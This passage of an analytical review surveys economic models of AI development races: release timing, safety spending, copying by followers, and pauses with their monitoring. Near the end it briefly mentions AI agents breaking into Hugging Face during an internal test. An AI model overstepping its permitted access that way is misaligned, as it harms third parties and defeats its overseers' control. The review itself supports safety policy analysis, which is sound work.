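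A more serious problem is that the chance of safety in the model depends only on research time, so an AGI that suddenly becomes ten times as valuable is still just as likely to be safe. Real safety research often concerns what an AI system can currently do, and a jump in capability may make some of it obsolete. Suppose that after three years V is 50 and the chance of safety is 78%, so the leader expects to gain about 7. A jump then doubles V to 100, but old safeguards work less well on the new system and the chance of safety falls to 39%. The leader now expects to lose 31 and is in the suicide region. A jump could also change the follower's share if the follower had a good reply to the new capability, as in Lohn's game.

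The model also can't be used to show how a possible jump affects the value of waiting, because the paper does not derive the optimal deployment date or price the option to wait, and leaves both to future research.

### Learning from a competitor's release

Choi and colleagues extend their two-period model to two firms and find that competition can also make firms release too late. Each firm can test its own model but can also wait to see what happens to its competitor's. Because many AI systems derive from a few underlying models, a fault in one firm's model may well be present in the other's. If one firm releases early and its model proves safe, it keeps a larger share of the market when the other firm enters later.

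The next table applies their formulas to the earlier numbers: a 30% chance that a model is unsafe, a gain of 100 a period from a safe model and a loss of 300 from an unsafe one. Two firms selling at the same time share the market and the losses. In the columns where the early firm keeps 90% or 75% of the market, tests catch every unsafe model and the correlation between the two models' safety is 0.5. In the 55% column, tests catch 85% of unsafe models, and the two models are either both safe or both unsafe.

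| | Early firm keeps 90% | Early firm keeps 75% | Early firm keeps 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both release early | 30 each | 30 each | 25 each |
| Both test first | 40 each | 40 each | 22.5 each |
| One releases early, one tests | 44 and 16 | 35 and 25 | 18.5 and 31.5 |

When the early firm keeps 90%, each firm does better to release early whatever the other does. Each ends up with 30, although both could have had 40. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. At 75%, each firm does better to do what it expects the other to do, whether that is testing or releasing early. The firms may then race only because each is afraid of missing out.

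At 55% the problem is reversed. Each firm does better to test first, because it hopes that its competitor will release early and show whether both models are safe. Both firms therefore test, and each gets 22.5 instead of the 25 it would have got if both had released early. Firms can also hold back when their models have unrelated faults, if each hopes that the other's model will fail and leave it without a competitor.

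Similar faults sometimes make firms less cautious. In the 90% column, testing first would also be an equilibrium if the two models' faults were unrelated. Correlation makes it more likely that both models are safe, so the early firm is more likely to face a later entrant and benefit from its head start. A policy that encourages variety among underlying models could therefore weaken the race.

Choi and colleagues judge whether there is "too little" early release by the firms' joint profit. If a catastrophe would do great harm to society and both periods matter about equally, the public does best when neither firm releases early, so it benefits when each firm waits for the other. Their analysis assumes that one period on the market shows for certain whether a model is safe, and that withdrawing a model stops the harm. A capability jump weakens the case for waiting to learn from a competitor,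 because a clean safety record for a model that lacks the new capability is poor evidence about whether that capability is safe.

A mandatory waiting period before release could lower the quality of AI systems. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, finds this effect in a model where firms race to announce their systems and quality is fixed at the announcement. A minimum quality standard avoids the problem in that model. This objection to waiting periods would be weaker if developers could keep improving safeguards during the wait, so the result is at most a reason to check what a rule allows them to change in that time.

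### When the developer that is behind takes the risk

In the models so far, the competitors are equals. In the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when a state that is behind in a technology race will deploy something it does not yet understand. In their model, two states gain knowledge at random over time. At any point a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The first state to deploy successfully wins, and an accident is a disaster for both. At the highest level of knowledge, deployment is completely safe.

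If a disaster costs each state 1, losing the race costs e, which is between 0 and 1. Stafford and colleagues call e enmity, since it measures how badly each state would take the other's victory. Consider a laggard that is certain to lose if it waits. Deploying now gives it a 40% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise it loses. Its expected cost is e if it waits and 0.1 + 0.5e if it deploys, so it deploys when e is above 0.2. If its chance of winning were only 5%, it would deploy only when e was above 0.67. (In the full model the laggard may also catch up, which makes waiting more attractive.)

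A close race can therefore be safer or more dangerous than an unequal one. When enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is weak, the laggard waits, and the danger rises if it catches up and begins to deploy. When enmity is high and the laggard's technology is fairly good, it deploys while still behind, despite the risk. If it then catches up, the danger falls, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. The leader may also deploy earlier than it would like, to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

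Making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one example with e at 0.3, Stafford and colleagues look at the safest equilibrium for each level of accident risk from the most powerful version a state can build. If that risk is above about 20%, both states wait until the laggard catches up, and then deploy a less powerful version. If the risk is below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they can. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% therefore increases the chance of a disaster, because each state becomes willing to deploy sooner. Further reductions do make the race safer.

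A capability jump matters here in a way it does not in *Strategic Preemption*. At an enmity of 0.5 and an accident risk of 10%, a laggard with a 5% chance of winning waits, but it gambles if a sudden gain in capability raises that chance to 40%. The draft is about states seeking a decisive military or political advantage, whereas most companies that come second lose income rather than their independence. Enmity is therefore probably lower between companies, although it might be higher for one close to bankruptcy.

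### What followers gain from the leader's releases

In *Strategic Preemption*, the leader wins by deploying, and in the model of Choi and colleagues, early release earns a larger market share. Neither model includes a competitor that copies the leader's capability. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, argues that Chinese developers gain a great deal from such copying, so US developers could hold models back longer and lose less of their lead than people expect.

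The best-known method of copying is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", a term from cycling, where a rider saves effort by staying close behind another. A follower can also copy research methods that have already worked, buy training data months later at a much lower price, or steal secrets.

ChinaTalk takes its estimates largely from other organisations. Epoch AI puts Chinese models about seven months behind US ones on average. The think tank IFP estimates that leading US developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP attributes the six and a half months missing from that lead to distillation. ChinaTalk concludes that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow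 the US so closely.

A simple calculation shows how this could let US developers delay releases while losing less of their lead. Suppose that Chinese developers stay seven months behind the newest US model they can use, but never fall more than 13 months behind the most advanced US model, because their own research would get them that far. If US developers keep working but hold every model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers fall 13 months behind the models inside US companies and remain seven months behind the models on sale. Each further month of delay shortens the US lead in public models by a month, because Chinese developers fall no further behind the internal models. An extra delay of 12 months would therefore leave them only one month behind the public models.

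These figures are uncertain. IFP had little evidence for its estimate of the effect of distillation, and other estimates vary considerably. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but US developers often keep their best models internal for months, while some evidence suggests that Chinese developers release theirs quickly. The ChinaTalk article therefore adds about two months to the current US lead, based on its author's personal estimate. If IFP is right about distillation, the lead without copying would then be closer to 15 or 16 months than 13 or 14. The author also suspects that IFP's six and a half months is too low for drafting as a whole, since it covers only distillation.

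Followers may already be learning less from released models through distillation, which means training on another model's outputs. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic has early evidence that hiding its models' full reasoning, together with other protections, has cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI reports that its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning has fallen from 54% to under 1%. If these protections last, delaying a release will slow followers less, so the leader will give up more of its lead by waiting. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them, and customers can still see what a model does when it edits files or runs tests on their computers. The Council on Foreign Relations published the view that the United States probably cannot stop Chinese distillation completely. Anthropic wants policymakers to disrupt it to protect the American lead,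 which would also benefit Anthropic.

The argument applies better to a delay by all leading US developers than to a delay by one. If Anthropic held its model back while OpenAI released a similar one, Chinese developers could learn from OpenAI's model, and Anthropic would lose customers to OpenAI without slowing any follower. Delay is also less effective against theft, leaks and the spread of research ideas, which can all happen without a public release.

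Copying also changes the incentive to be first. In *Strategic Preemption*, a follower that can copy the leader's system will probably get a larger share of the prize. If its share rises from zero to 30%, the preemption threshold after one year rises from 25 to 64, so the developers have less reason to hurry. However, a follower may copy a model's capabilities without copying the work that made it safe. In Stafford and colleagues' terms, a release can then give a laggard that would have waited a good enough chance of winning to take the gamble.

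## How much to spend on safety during a race

A developer must decide how much to spend on safety long before it has a model to release. Spending more on safety lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt everyone, but also lowers the developer's own chance of reaching the new capability first. Because each developer bears the full burden of its caution and receives only part of the benefit, developers that choose separately usually spend less on safety than they would if they decided together.

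### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this trade-off that later work builds on. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is again enmity.

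Suppose every team's capability is public and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ to overtake. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams. The second team therefore overtakes if s is above Δ/e, so Δ/e is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's AI has a 40% chance of being safe at that level.

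In this model, the risk of disaster usually rises as teams know more. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows even its own capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if all capabilities are public. A team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning and would suffer from its own carelessness, whereas a leader that finds a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. When enmity is low, public information can be safer than private information. With e and μ both at 0.5, the risk is 67% with public information and 78% with private information, though complete ignorance is still safest, at 50%.

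These results assume that even the smallest advantage guarantees winning the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies the same trade-off in races between states, under different assumptions about what each side knows. An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), assumes that an advantage only improves the odds of winning. In that model, competitors compete less when they learn that they are far apart and cut corners when they learn that they are close. The corner-cutting effect dominates only when small advantages are highly decisive. In less decisive races, public information is often safer than private information.

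Commercial AI is probably not very decisive in this sense, because customers can switch to a better model a few months later. That weakens the case for keeping test results secret from competitors, although a race for AGI might be different. The draft also finds that the race is more dangerous if the losing side's system can cause a disaster, because losers tend to be the less capable competitors, who cut more corners, and because each side is tempted to rely on the other's caution.

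### The number of firms and their resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how market structure affects the way firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom". In the model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk. Below a critical number of firms, each expects to gain from the arrival of AGI. Above that number, firms expect to lose but race anyway. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it lowers the risk below the critical number and raises it above.

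A small example with the same basic features produces all of these effects. Its formulas and numbers are illustrative and don't come from the paper. Each firm puts a share σ of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of reaching AGI in any short period is proportional to what it spends on speed, and if it wins, the chance of disaster is σ. A safe AGI is worth V to the winner and nothing to the others, but every firm loses D in a disaster. In the table, V and D are both 100, firms discount the future by 5% a year, and AGI would arrive after 20 months on average if the whole industry spent everything on speed.

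| Firms sharing the same pool | Chance of disaster (σ) | Average payoff per firm when AGI arrives | Chance of disaster if every firm's resources double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.9% | +17 | 21.2% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 0 | 25.0% |
| 5 | 27.5% | −13 | 27.9% |

Fragmentation raises σ because a firm's own carelessness hurts it mainly when it wins. A firm with half the industry's resources wins half the time, so its own safety matters a good deal to it. A firm with a fifth of the resources wins one race in five, and its rivals lose most of what it gains by going faster.

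The critical number of firms in this example is n = 2 + V/D, which equals three. This follows because firms that expect to break even choose σ = V/(2(V + D)), and n firms break even when (1 − σ)V/n = σD.

With five firms, each expects to lose 10 in present value by racing. A firm that stopped spending on speed while the other four continued would expect to lose 20, because it would still suffer from their disasters but have no chance of the prize. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. The firms are in much the same position as those in the "suicide region" of *Strategic Preemption*, except that here they can choose how safe to make their systems.

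Extra resources bring the end of the race closer. If firms expect to gain from that end, a firm that doesn't win this month still has good prospects, so it has less reason to cut corners to finish now. If they expect to lose, the next rival's disaster is closer, so a firm has more reason to try to win at once. The effects in the example are small, and neither the example nor the paper's abstract shows whether the real AI industry is above or below the critical number. A limit on computing power could therefore raise or lower the risk. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capability. The economists also see merit in a public AI project that puts safety first, since private firms would respond by being more careful.

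Fewer firms may not always be safer. In *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), a model by one of the same economists, the danger arises as soon as there are two competitors, but adding more makes the players less reckless. All players choose the same level of activity, and only the most reckless player determines which levels can be equilibria. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams can also reduce risk if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Extra teams then make it less likely that the winner is a weak team taking large risks. With e at 0.5 and μ at 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

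### What pushes labs to go faster

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the reasons for haste and estimate the size of each. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to put into capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest serves customers. A lab therefore spends on safety mostly by taking more time, which lets it reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge.

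Gan measures the effect of delay by the "value of a month", which is how much one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the monthly hazards, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). If the value of a month is 1%, a month's delay lowers H by 0.01. The value can be negative because, although delay gives safety researchers more time, it also leaves the world exposed to existing models for longer.

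For a lab, a month's delay has two costs. Its profits arrive later, which costs 0.25% at a discount rate of 3% a year. It also becomes less likely to win the commercial prize, which costs another 2.5% in the calibration. The total is 2.75%. But each lab creates only a third of the industry's hazard, so a delay by one lab brings only a third of the safety benefit that a delay by all three would bring. The lab therefore accepts a month's delay only if the value of a month is at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%. Gan calls this the racing hurdle, and for N labs it is:

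racing hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, and κ measures how much a head start helps to win the prize. With κ at 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Labs that agreed on a common pace would count the whole safety benefit and lose no ground to each other, so their hurdle would be only r, or 0.25%. The racing hurdle therefore has three parts:

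- discounting (r): 0.25% a month
- harm to others that the lab ignores ((N − 1)r): 0.50% a month
- the contest for the prize (κ(N − 1)π): 7.5% a month

The next table gives the outcome when Gan removes one cause of haste or both. (The 37 months in the second row come from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates to the 3.1% share.)

| | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
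|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs count all the harm from their own research | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, which removes both causes | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Ending the contest alone closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule. If labs already count all the harm from their own research, ending the contest closes only 39% of the original gap. The contest's share depends on which cause is removed first, because the contest and the uncounted harm multiply each other's effects. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives every private gain from speed three times as much weight relative to the hazard as it would if it counted all of it. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains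 65% of the gap.

### How much of this is measurement

These figures come from a worked example and from Gan's assumptions, and none of them is an estimate of what real labs do or of how dangerous AI is. The worked example, by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, supplies the 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the 40% risk that Gan uses to work out how productive safety research is. Gan assumes the 5% safety share, the 50% prize share and computing power that doubles every six months. For the contest figure, Gan also assumes that racing labs put 50% of their computing power into research. Gan chooses the value of κ that makes 50% an equilibrium, so any part of the hurdle that discounting and ignored harm cannot explain is attributed to the contest.

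The finding that the prize is the main cause of racing depends on a high estimate of the danger. If racing carried a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest would explain only 44% of the gap on average. Below about 11.8%, discounting and ignored harm would push labs past the 50% share even without a contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median probabilities of 5% to 10%. Those surveys do not assume a rapid takeoff, so they probably understate the risk that matters in this model.

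The common rule's near-total halt to research also depends on the model's assumption that computing power keeps doubling however slowly labs go. Computing power grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months, so 0.06% of it at the end is more than all the computing power at the start. Labs that had no better AI systems to sell for years might not be able to pay for that growth.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six AI and chip companies promised safety controls and audits. The Accord sets no limit on speed, so the racing hurdle stays at 8.3% and labs go as fast as before. Audits might still lead labs to spend more on safety. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%, but labs would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, leaving less for customers.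 A common rule with the same safety share would cut the risk to 4.1%.

The conclusion about speed follows almost directly from the assumption that audits affect only safety work. Audits could also slow a lab down if their findings led it to postpone a training run, but the model leaves this out. The calculation of what extra safety spending achieves is more useful. A fivefold increase is worthwhile even though labs offset part of it by going faster, but the remaining risk is still above one half.

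Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about what one careful firm can do. According to the Harris School, their model implies that if one firm credibly commits to slowing down, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, a small act of restraint makes rivals slow down only if the prize is large enough compared with what every surviving lab keeps. With three labs, the prize must be more than three times as large, and in the baseline it is exactly three times as large. If one lab cuts its research share to the 0.06% set by the common rule, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three labs.

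Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if each published its capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance every lab's capability, so each lab would bear the full hazard its research added. This requires much more than telling rivals how far a lab has got, which Armstrong and colleagues found dangerous. Real releases come late and leave out private research. They also reach foreign competitors, which Gan's model omits.

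### How a capability jump changes safety spending

A jump in capability can change the prize, the hazard, the productivity of safety research and the number of serious rivals. The table shows how the racing labs in Gan's model respond to several of these changes when κ, the effect of a head start, stays the same. In the rows for longer and shorter periods, Gan keeps the risk at 75% for a research share of 50%.

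| Change | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 75% |
| Prize is 75% of industry value, not 50% | 95% | 81% |
| Prize is 25% of industry value | 8.4% | 49% |
| Safety research is 25% less productive | 95% | 89% |
| Safety research is 25% more productive | 61% | 66% |
| Full-speed period lasts 12 months, not 18 | 95% | 79% |
| Full-speed period lasts 36 months | 33% | 66% |
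| Two labs, not three | 11% | 53% |
| Four labs | 95% | 81% |

A larger prize for the winner makes labs spend less on safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if a jump makes losing matter twice as much, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1, the safety level that a leader can maintain halves. In the three-firm example, doubling the prize V raises the chance of disaster from 25% to 31%, even though each firm's average payoff rises from 0 to 14. But if a jump makes all surviving labs more valuable, whoever wins, the prize becomes a smaller share of the total and the labs in Gan's model slow down.

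A worse potential disaster has the opposite effect and makes firms more careful. Doubling D, the size of the disaster, lowers the chance of disaster in the three-firm example from 25% to 18%. In *Strategic Preemption*, by contrast, the size of the disaster did not affect the decision to deploy first. Gan's labs also become more careful if the hazard rises in the same proportion at every level of capability, because the value of a month rises with it.

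But a jump may raise the danger of each month without making delay more useful. If capability grows from the start to the end of Gan's period in nine months instead of 18, the same total danger is concentrated in half the time, so each extra month of exposure adds more of it. Waiting still adds roughly as much safety knowledge as before, but the value of a month at a 50% research share falls from about 8% to less than 5%. Labs therefore race at the maximum, 95%. So a sudden gain in capability can make a lab less willing to wait just when outsiders would most like it to.

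If a jump in capability makes familiar safety methods work less well, each month of delay adds less protection. In Gan's calibration, a 25% fall in the productivity of safety research is enough to make racing labs raise capability research to 95% of their computing power. Labs under a common rule instead cut it from 0.06% to 0.01%, because they need more time to reach the same level of safety. The best response for each racing lab is therefore the opposite of the right response for the industry as a whole.

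If safety research becomes more productive, racing labs also speed up, since there is less hazard left for delay to remove. They give back between 26% and 34% of the safety gain at the higher yields that Gan tests, so the risk still falls. Gan assumes that safety knowledge keeps its value for later models. If a jump made a year's worth of that knowledge useless, the hazard at every later level of capability would be 2.8 times as high as expected. (When to do safety research, given this danger, is a separate question about timing.)

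A jump by one lab may also leave fewer serious rivals. In Gan's model, going from three labs to two reduces research from 50% to 11% of computing power. Armstrong and colleagues' formula similarly lets a leader that pulls away be safer. At an enmity of 0.5, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the level of safety the leader can maintain from 40% to 80%. If a follower copies the new capability and closes the gap to 0.1, that level drops to 20%. A jump is therefore likely to reduce safety spending if every developer can soon reproduce it, but a developer that keeps the jump to itself can spend more. That developer would still have to consider the laggards that Stafford and colleagues describe, which may deploy a risky system because they are behind.

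## When competitors can slow down or stop together

The common rule in Gan's race model made catastrophe much less likely, but Gan assumed the labs would obey it. A rule that nobody can enforce works only if each developer finds it in its own interest to hold back. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

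Three models from 2026 are about when self-interest is enough to make competitors slow down or stop together. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms can only continue or stop permanently. In a later model by the same two economists, firms can change speed at any time. In the third model, by a separate team, two states choose once between a race and a moratorium.

### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms improve their technology at the same fixed speed until they decide to stop, and a firm that stops can never resume. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While the more advanced technology is still improving, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Once both firms have stopped, they keep earning profits without this risk.

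A firm deciding whether to continue for another moment compares the rate at which progress would raise its profits with the hazard, and stops when the hazard is higher. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, this comparison sets a minimum and a maximum for how far the technology advances. The minimum is how far a firm would take it if its rival had made no progress. The maximum is how far a firm would take it if both were equally advanced and the firm believed its rival was about to stop.

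In one of the paper's examples, a firm that is level with its rival can raise its profits at a rate of 0.8 a year by improving its technology. A larger share of the market accounts for 0.5 of this, and a more valuable market accounts for the other 0.3. If both firms advance together, their shares stay the same and each gains only 0.3. The hazard starts at 0.2 a year and doubles every 21 months. The paper doesn't specify a unit of time, so the figures here treat it as a year. The table applies the paper's formulas to this example.

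| | Time until the firms stop | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Best date for a joint stop, counting both firms' profits | 1.0 years | 22% |
| Lower limit under competition | 1.9 years | 44% |
| Upper limit under competition | 3.5 years | 78% |

The upper limit holds because either firm can end the race there. If one firm stops after 3.5 years, the other sees this and has no reason to go on alone, because the hazard now exceeds anything it could gain. The same is true with more than two firms, since each stop prompts the next. However, this only keeps the firms from going beyond 3.5 years. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh plot for an example of this kind, both firms continue to the upper limit, although both would prefer to stop together after one year.

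The result also depends on the danger ending when development ends. If existing technology stays dangerous, a firm that stops is still exposed to the hazard it has created. It then compares its profit growth with λ′/(r + λ), where λ is the hazard, λ′ is how fast the hazard is rising and r is the discount rate. In the example this fraction cannot exceed 0.4, so two level firms would never stop. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect, because a firm already exposed to a severe hazard has little future profit to protect.

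### Monitoring and trust

Firms may not learn immediately that a rival has stopped. The firm that stops first then falls behind, and the risk of disaster continues because its rival, not yet knowing, keeps racing. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a random delay before the news arrives. In their example, each firm currently earns 1 a year and discounts the future at 10% a year. Its own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5 a year, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.25. The hazard rate is 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster within a year if the race continues. The next table gives the value of a firm's future profits.

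| | Average delay of 2 years | Average delay of 1 month |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10 | 10 |
| The rival stops now, and the firm stops when it hears | 5.5 | 9.6 |
| The firm stops now, and the rival stops when it hears | 3.2 | 9.1 |
| Both firms race forever | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Racing forever is an equilibrium only if the average delay in news is longer than 15 years. With a shorter delay, both firms eventually stop, but each would rather stop second because it can keep improving its technology after its rival has stopped. Shortening the delay from two years to one month reduces this advantage from 2.3 to 0.5. Firms therefore hold out for less time, and the technology goes only slightly past the upper limit.

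When news travels faster, a firm also loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. Compared with stopping at the same moment as its rival, it loses 4.5 if the news takes two years to arrive, but only 0.4 if it takes one month. This matters when a firm doubts that its rival will ever stop.

Fudenberg and Koh represent this doubt with two types of firm: a "rational" firm that follows its own interest, and a "crazy" one that never stops whatever happens. With the two-year delay, the outcome depends on the probability that each firm gives to its rival being rational:

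- Below 8.7%, no firm ever stops, and disaster is certain.
- Between 8.7% and 17.4%, rational firms may all stop at once or may all race forever. Each is willing to stop if it expects a rational rival to stop at the same moment, but not to go first.
- Above 17.4%, stopping first is better than a race that never ends. The chance that two rational firms race forever falls quickly as trust rises, and is at most 4.4% when trust is 50%.

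These thresholds are low because the hazard is high. If the hazard is 0.6 a year instead of 1, the middle zone disappears and firms need at least 38% trust. The thresholds also concern more than irrational developers. A developer that sincerely believed the danger was negligible would keep going just like a "crazy" one, so its rivals have to judge its opinions about risk as well as its honesty.

Better monitoring can make matters worse before it makes them better. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If firms take more than 2.3 years on average to see what a rival has done, rational firms can still agree to stop at the same moment. If the average delay is between 7 months and 2.3 years, they race forever in every equilibrium, because a firm now loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, while stopping first is still too risky. If the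 delay is below 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. If each firm thinks the chance that its rival is rational is below 4.7%, even instant monitoring does not help, because it shows what the rival has done but not what it will do next.

### Slowing to the pace of safety research

Real pauses, such as Anthropic's announced six-week delay, are temporary. *Racing to Ruin* notes that its upper limit no longer applies if firms can resume, because the threat of resuming can support both longer races and earlier stops. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses this case. In its model, two firms can each choose any speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or institutional preparedness, advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. While the more capable firm is at or below the threshold,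 there is no risk of disaster. While it is above the threshold, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any time, even if the firms have paused.

A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β, where α is larger than β. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with the threshold, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is lower than this, each firm can do better by racing than by pacing forever, so permanent pacing is not an equilibrium. If the rival races anyway, racing too makes a firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)α, so racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds this higher figure.

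Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.25, the discount rate is 30% a year and safety advances at half of full speed. The two cutoffs are then 12.5% and 25% a year. The table applies the paper's formulas to these numbers, for firms that all start at the threshold. The hazard is the same at every point above the threshold.

| Hazard above the threshold | What the firms can sustain | Longest delay in revealing progress that pacing survives |
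|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | Racing | n/a |
| 13% a year | Racing or pacing | 3 months |
| 15% a year | Racing or pacing | 14 months |
| 20% a year | Racing or pacing | 4.5 years |
| 30% a year | Pacing | Any |

At a disaster rate of 10% a year, the firms race even though the chance of disaster within ten years is 63%. Both prefer racing to pacing, so this is not a coordination failure. They count only their own lost profits, and pacing would be easier to sustain if they also counted harm to the public. Permanent pacing is impossible here even if firms can reward and punish each other for past behaviour. If they discount the future heavily enough, the only possible outcome is perpetual racing.

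At 20%, pacing is worth 5.7 to each firm and racing only 4, but neither firm can get the better outcome alone. If its rival races regardless, a firm that slows down gets a short period of safety and loses its lead. The firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other speeds up. (Cooperation between firms is not always safe: under some conditions, they earn more by taking turns to develop above the threshold than by pacing.)

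Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but it may not end the race. If safety advances at 90% of full speed, the cutoffs fall to 2.5% and 5% a year, and firms that face a constant hazard of 20% no longer race. If the hazard instead starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, firms may still race, because they move away from the threshold very slowly and the danger they face shrinks along with their gain from racing.

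With the same illustrative numbers, suppose that each year's worth of full-speed progress above the threshold adds a fixed amount to the annual hazard. Racing is still an equilibrium if that amount is at most 22 percentage points when safety research advances at half speed, or 6.7 points when it advances at 90% of full speed. The limit never falls below 2.5 points, however close safety research comes to full speed. Fast enough safety research is therefore guaranteed to remove the racing equilibrium only if the danger appears abruptly at the threshold.

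Pacing also requires that safety is not already too far behind. With a constant hazard of 20%, two equally advanced firms above the threshold pause if safety can catch up within about 15 months, and race forever if it needs longer. The model assumes that both firms know exactly where the threshold is, whereas OpenAI took 25 days to decide whether an AI model it had built had crossed one. The firms also cannot speed up safety by spending more on it, because the threshold advances at the same rate whatever they do.

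### Hidden progress and the time to respond

In an extension of the pacing model, a firm can race in secret until it deploys the result. By the time its rival notices and starts to race, the firm has a lead that the rival cannot close. The last column of the table above gives the longest delay at which the threat of a later race still deters secret racing. At a hazard of 13%, just above the lower cutoff, a delay of more than three months makes pacing impossible. At 30%, pacing remains possible whatever the delay, because a firm would not want to race even if its rival never found out.

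Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from revealing internal progress early, for example through "embedded evaluators", independent testers such as METR who work inside the company. Their extension probably understates the case for early disclosure, because it treats a model as harmless until its developer deploys it. Models can cause harm before then, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

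Finding a violation is useful only if there is still time to respond, and monitoring costs money. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes both in a model of a pause between two countries. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances in secret and the other fails to respond in time. A 32% chance of being caught in time removes the incentive to cheat, because cheating then yields an average of 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as pausing. However, a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time.

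At the start of the pause in Gan's model, the country that is behind would need 12 months to overtake the leader in secret. After two years, it would need only 5.7 months, because both countries keep adding computing power. As this time shrinks, inspectors must check more often to catch it. After 18.9 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring lets the agreement last 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. Gan has no evidence for the countries' payoffs, so these figures only illustrate how an agreement can become harder to sustain even if both countries comply.

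### Two states and a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, ask whether two rival states could prefer a moratorium on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every field). Each state chooses once, either to race or to pause. If both make the same choice, the more capable state wins with probability

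P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

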